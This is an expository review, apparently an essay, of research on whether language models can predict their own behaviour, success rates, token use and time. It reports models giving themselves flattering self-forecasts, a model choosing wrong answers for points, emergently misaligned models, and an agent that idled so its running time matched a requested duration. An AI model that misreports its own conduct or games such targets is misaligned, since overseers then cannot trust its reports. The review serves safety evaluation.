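Someone who predicts that they will be hungrier at one o'clock than at ten will probably be right, but anyone who knows when people eat lunch could make the same prediction. Similarly, if most assistants give way more often on law questions than on arithmetic, a model can use that general knowledge to predict that it will do the same. Its forecasts show self-knowledge only if they fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour, or better than forecasts about assistants in general fit that behaviour.

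The 0.35 for other models' answers makes the case against self-knowledge look slightly stronger than it is, because averaging several forecasts removes some of their noise. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem in another comparison by scoring each model's forecasts against every model's behaviour. On average, the forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the forecaster's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

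A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. On exam accuracy, almost all the reliably measurable variation was common to the models, since they found the same subjects hard. On the airline evaluation, about 97% of it was specific to each model, yet self-forecasts made from the exact items had a correlation of only 0.11. This low correlation is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because the test had just seven situations per model, and the model saw only how each conversation opened, so it also had to predict what the customer would do.

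After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models, forecasts made from the exact items still correlated weakly with the model's behaviour (0.12). This could be self-knowledge, or the model may have picked up something in the items that the other models' average did not reflect.

Running the model on similar situations did not work well either. The researchers had another model invent scenarios from each description, ran the tested model on them and used its behaviour as the forecast. The correlation averaged 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction. Even a full self-simulation predicts a rate only if the imagined situations resemble the real ones.

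### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did shift its forecasts, consistently in its own favor. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their description-only forecasts were 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

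Clearer questions could make the bias worse. In one evaluation, a model could earn more points on an exam by choosing an answer it believed to be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would do so 75% of the time when the choice was described abstractly, and 0% when it was described explicitly as picking the wrong answer for points.

A model's forecasts of its own behaviour may be inaccurate because it is reluctant to disclose that behaviour. To test this, the researchers borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model reported only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, so it never had to disclose the sensitive one directly. The researchers then compared its totals for lists with and without that behaviour. The forecasts recovered in this way had an average correlation of 0.00 with the model's conduct. Simple reluctance therefore seems unlikely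 to be the whole explanation, though the study could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

Anyone assessing a model's safety should give little weight to its claim that "I would not do that". If its behavior can't be measured, asking it about AI agents in general produces an answer that is equally accurate and less flattering to the model.

### Larger models

The frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On four evaluations suited to the comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), which leaves room for a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to have more accurate self-reports, but a trend that strong could easily arise by chance with so few entries (p ≈ 0.12).

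When frontier models made better forecasts about themselves, for instance with reasoning switched on, their forecasts about agents in general also improved. They seem to have gained better knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which is useful for forecasting but doesn't include how they differ from other assistants.

### Training that moves its own target

One possible remedy is to fine-tune a model on a record of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using questionnaires about 151 kinds of behaviour. They measured how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This gap varies widely between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

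All four models became much better at predicting their own gaps on kinds of behaviour left out of the training. But the training also changed the gaps, by 4 to 27 percentage points on average, so a model trained on its old record may describe its earlier behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. Blandfort and Pawar say that the forecasts of Llama-3.3-70B, which changed most, also matched its old behaviour better, but their figures appear to show the opposite, with correlations of 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new.

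Measuring the model again and retraining it on the new record might change its behaviour again. The process settles only at a fixed point, where training on the record leaves the recorded behaviour unchanged. Gemma-4-31B, whose gaps moved by only 5 points, was close to a fixed point after one round.

A model's behaviour can also become easier to predict after training, which looks like a gain in self-knowledge. On the demographic-bias evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, even though that average includes no forecast by Llama. More than half of the apparent gain may therefore have come from Llama's behaviour becoming more like that of other models.

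### One reply and a habit

These results seem to conflict with Binder and colleagues' finding that models can learn to predict properties of their own short replies. Blandfort and Pawar repeated that kind of training on 30,000 examples and then tested both abilities.

| Model | Accuracy on single replies, before → after | Correlation of self-reports with conduct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
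| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right about 38% to 43% of the time on single replies, so the first ability clearly improved, but the second hardly changed.

Both findings can be true because the tasks need different information. When a model processes a prompt, its hidden states may already contain a property of the next reply, and training can teach it to report that property. A rate across many situations depends on how the model responds in all of them, and one forward pass on a description does not compute it. Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, fine-tuning on rates can only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, which would explain why their training did not carry over to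 other evaluations.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Models that had become broadly harmful through fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful without seeing any examples of their conduct, and these descriptions shifted back after further training corrected the behaviour. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in those fine-tuned on code.

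It is easier for a model to notice a large shift in its overall character than to rank 23 exam subjects by how readily it gives way in each. Its self-descriptions may also be another effect of the training, since a model that now produces harmful text on many subjects may produce it about itself. They could still serve as a warning sign without coming from introspection, because a warning sign only has to change with the behaviour.

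### Whether the answer will be right

Forecasts of success have a longer history. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, and showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. But some questions are hard for everyone, so a model can do well by judging only how hard the question is.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own hidden states predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's hidden states do. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each target model, they trained linear probes to predict from the hidden states for a question whether the target would answer it correctly. Some probes used the target's own states, and others used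 those of a different model that had processed the same question.

The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong; guessing gives 0.5. On the full test sets, access to the target model's own states gave no consistent advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that detected whether Llama knew an answer could usually predict whether Qwen did.

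Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on the target's own states now did better in all nine combinations of model and collection, by about 5%. They still had no advantage on mathematics problems. A plausible reason is that models have memorised different facts, and a hidden state can show whether the model has retrieved the relevant one. Whether a model will solve a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem, or on steps the model has not yet taken.

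Choosing questions on which the models disagree puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, though. If it has learned to detect the other model's success, it will necessarily be wrong on these questions. The same selection produced no gap in mathematics, which is some reassurance, but the signal of the other model's success may have been weaker there. The 5% is therefore modest evidence of model-specific information.

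*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* tests whether models can act on such information. In its Delegate Game, a model answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that can predict its own errors should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Most of the models showed some ability to do this, but the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly in an earlier test never exceeded 0.32. Part of that correlation may come from visible clues such as the question's length.

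### Success on long tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They switched off reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

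Experience helped some models. In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Both still predicted success far too often after seeing their own failures. The models' choices were broadly sensible given their forecasts, so overconfidence in the forecasts reduced their earnings.

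An agent's forecasts do not necessarily improve as it gets further into a task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call on a set of software repairs. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along.

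Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different pattern on 100 harder repairs. A separate copy of the model made the forecasts, either after reading the record so far at three points during the work or after reviewing the finished repair.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | On the finished repair |
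|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work, but by nearly the same amount whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. The lower forecasts were closer to the true success rate but not much use for deciding which attempts to stop. Confidence was high again when the copy saw a finished repair that looked plausible. Telling it to search for bugs first reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered forecasts for good and bad repairs almost equally, so a simple numerical correction would have worked better.

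*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a score pooling forecasts from many tasks and stages reflects task difficulty and the number of steps taken as well as real foresight. If long runs usually fail, an agent that lowers its forecast at every step will appear to predict well even if it cannot tell which long runs are likely to succeed.

### How errors grow with length

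Small misjudgements compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 but believes the probability is 0.995, and any mistake ruins the task, it overestimates its chance of success by a factor that grows with the number of steps.

| Steps | True chance of success | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% |

The forecast is almost right for ten steps and about twelve times too high for 500. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so their chances of success need not fall this fast, but they can still fall steeply. In one set of tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5 variants succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length and 7% at the longest. A model that always forecast 90% would be 3 points too low on the shortest tasks and 83 points too high on the longest.

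Models predict less success on harder tasks, but they do not lower their forecasts enough. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. On an easier set, the forecasts were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, they were too high by 15 and 41 points. Harder tasks are often longer, and this comparison does not separate the effects of difficulty and length.

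Cost has a more mechanical reason to be hard to forecast. An agent usually sends its whole history back through the model at every call, so early text is paid for again and again. If the first call reads L tokens and each call adds g more, then n calls read

nL + g × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

With L = 10,000 and g = 2,000, an agent reads 580,000 tokens over twenty calls and 1.96 million over forty. If it expects twenty calls but needs forty, it will underestimate its input by a factor of more than three.

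When Bai and colleagues asked agents to forecast their token use, the agents underestimated it, especially for input tokens. Their input forecasts stayed within a narrow range even as actual use rose into the millions. Token use also varied most between runs on the problems that used the most tokens, so even an ideal forecaster would have made larger errors on them.

An outside predictor can forecast an agent's token use as well as the agent can, without consulting it. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on records of earlier runs. For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, the model's forecast before the work began was off by 144,000 tokens on average, and the agent's own by 152,000. Once work was under way, their average errors in forecasting the remaining token use were 80,000 and 126,000, so the agent's forecasts improved less during the run than the statistical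 model's did. The agent was also overconfident. In a set of repeated runs, the ranges it gave at the start were supposed to contain the final token use 90% of the time but did so only 53% of the time, compared with 82% for the statistical model's ranges.

Forecasts of time tend to err in the other direction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) report in *AgentTime* that recent agents mostly overestimate how long they will take. Garikaparthi found estimates that were off by a factor of five to ten on six tasks involving several steps and tools. In the single-reply tests, OLMo3-7B's estimates were slightly too high for trivial tasks and fell to about 40% of the true time for the hardest. A forecaster that gives similar estimates for every task will likewise overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

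An agent with a clock can also make a time forecast come true. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, compared with 4% for Claude Fable 5.1. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed and could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then slept. Its running time matched the request, but that is little evidence of whether it could have predicted how long the work would take.
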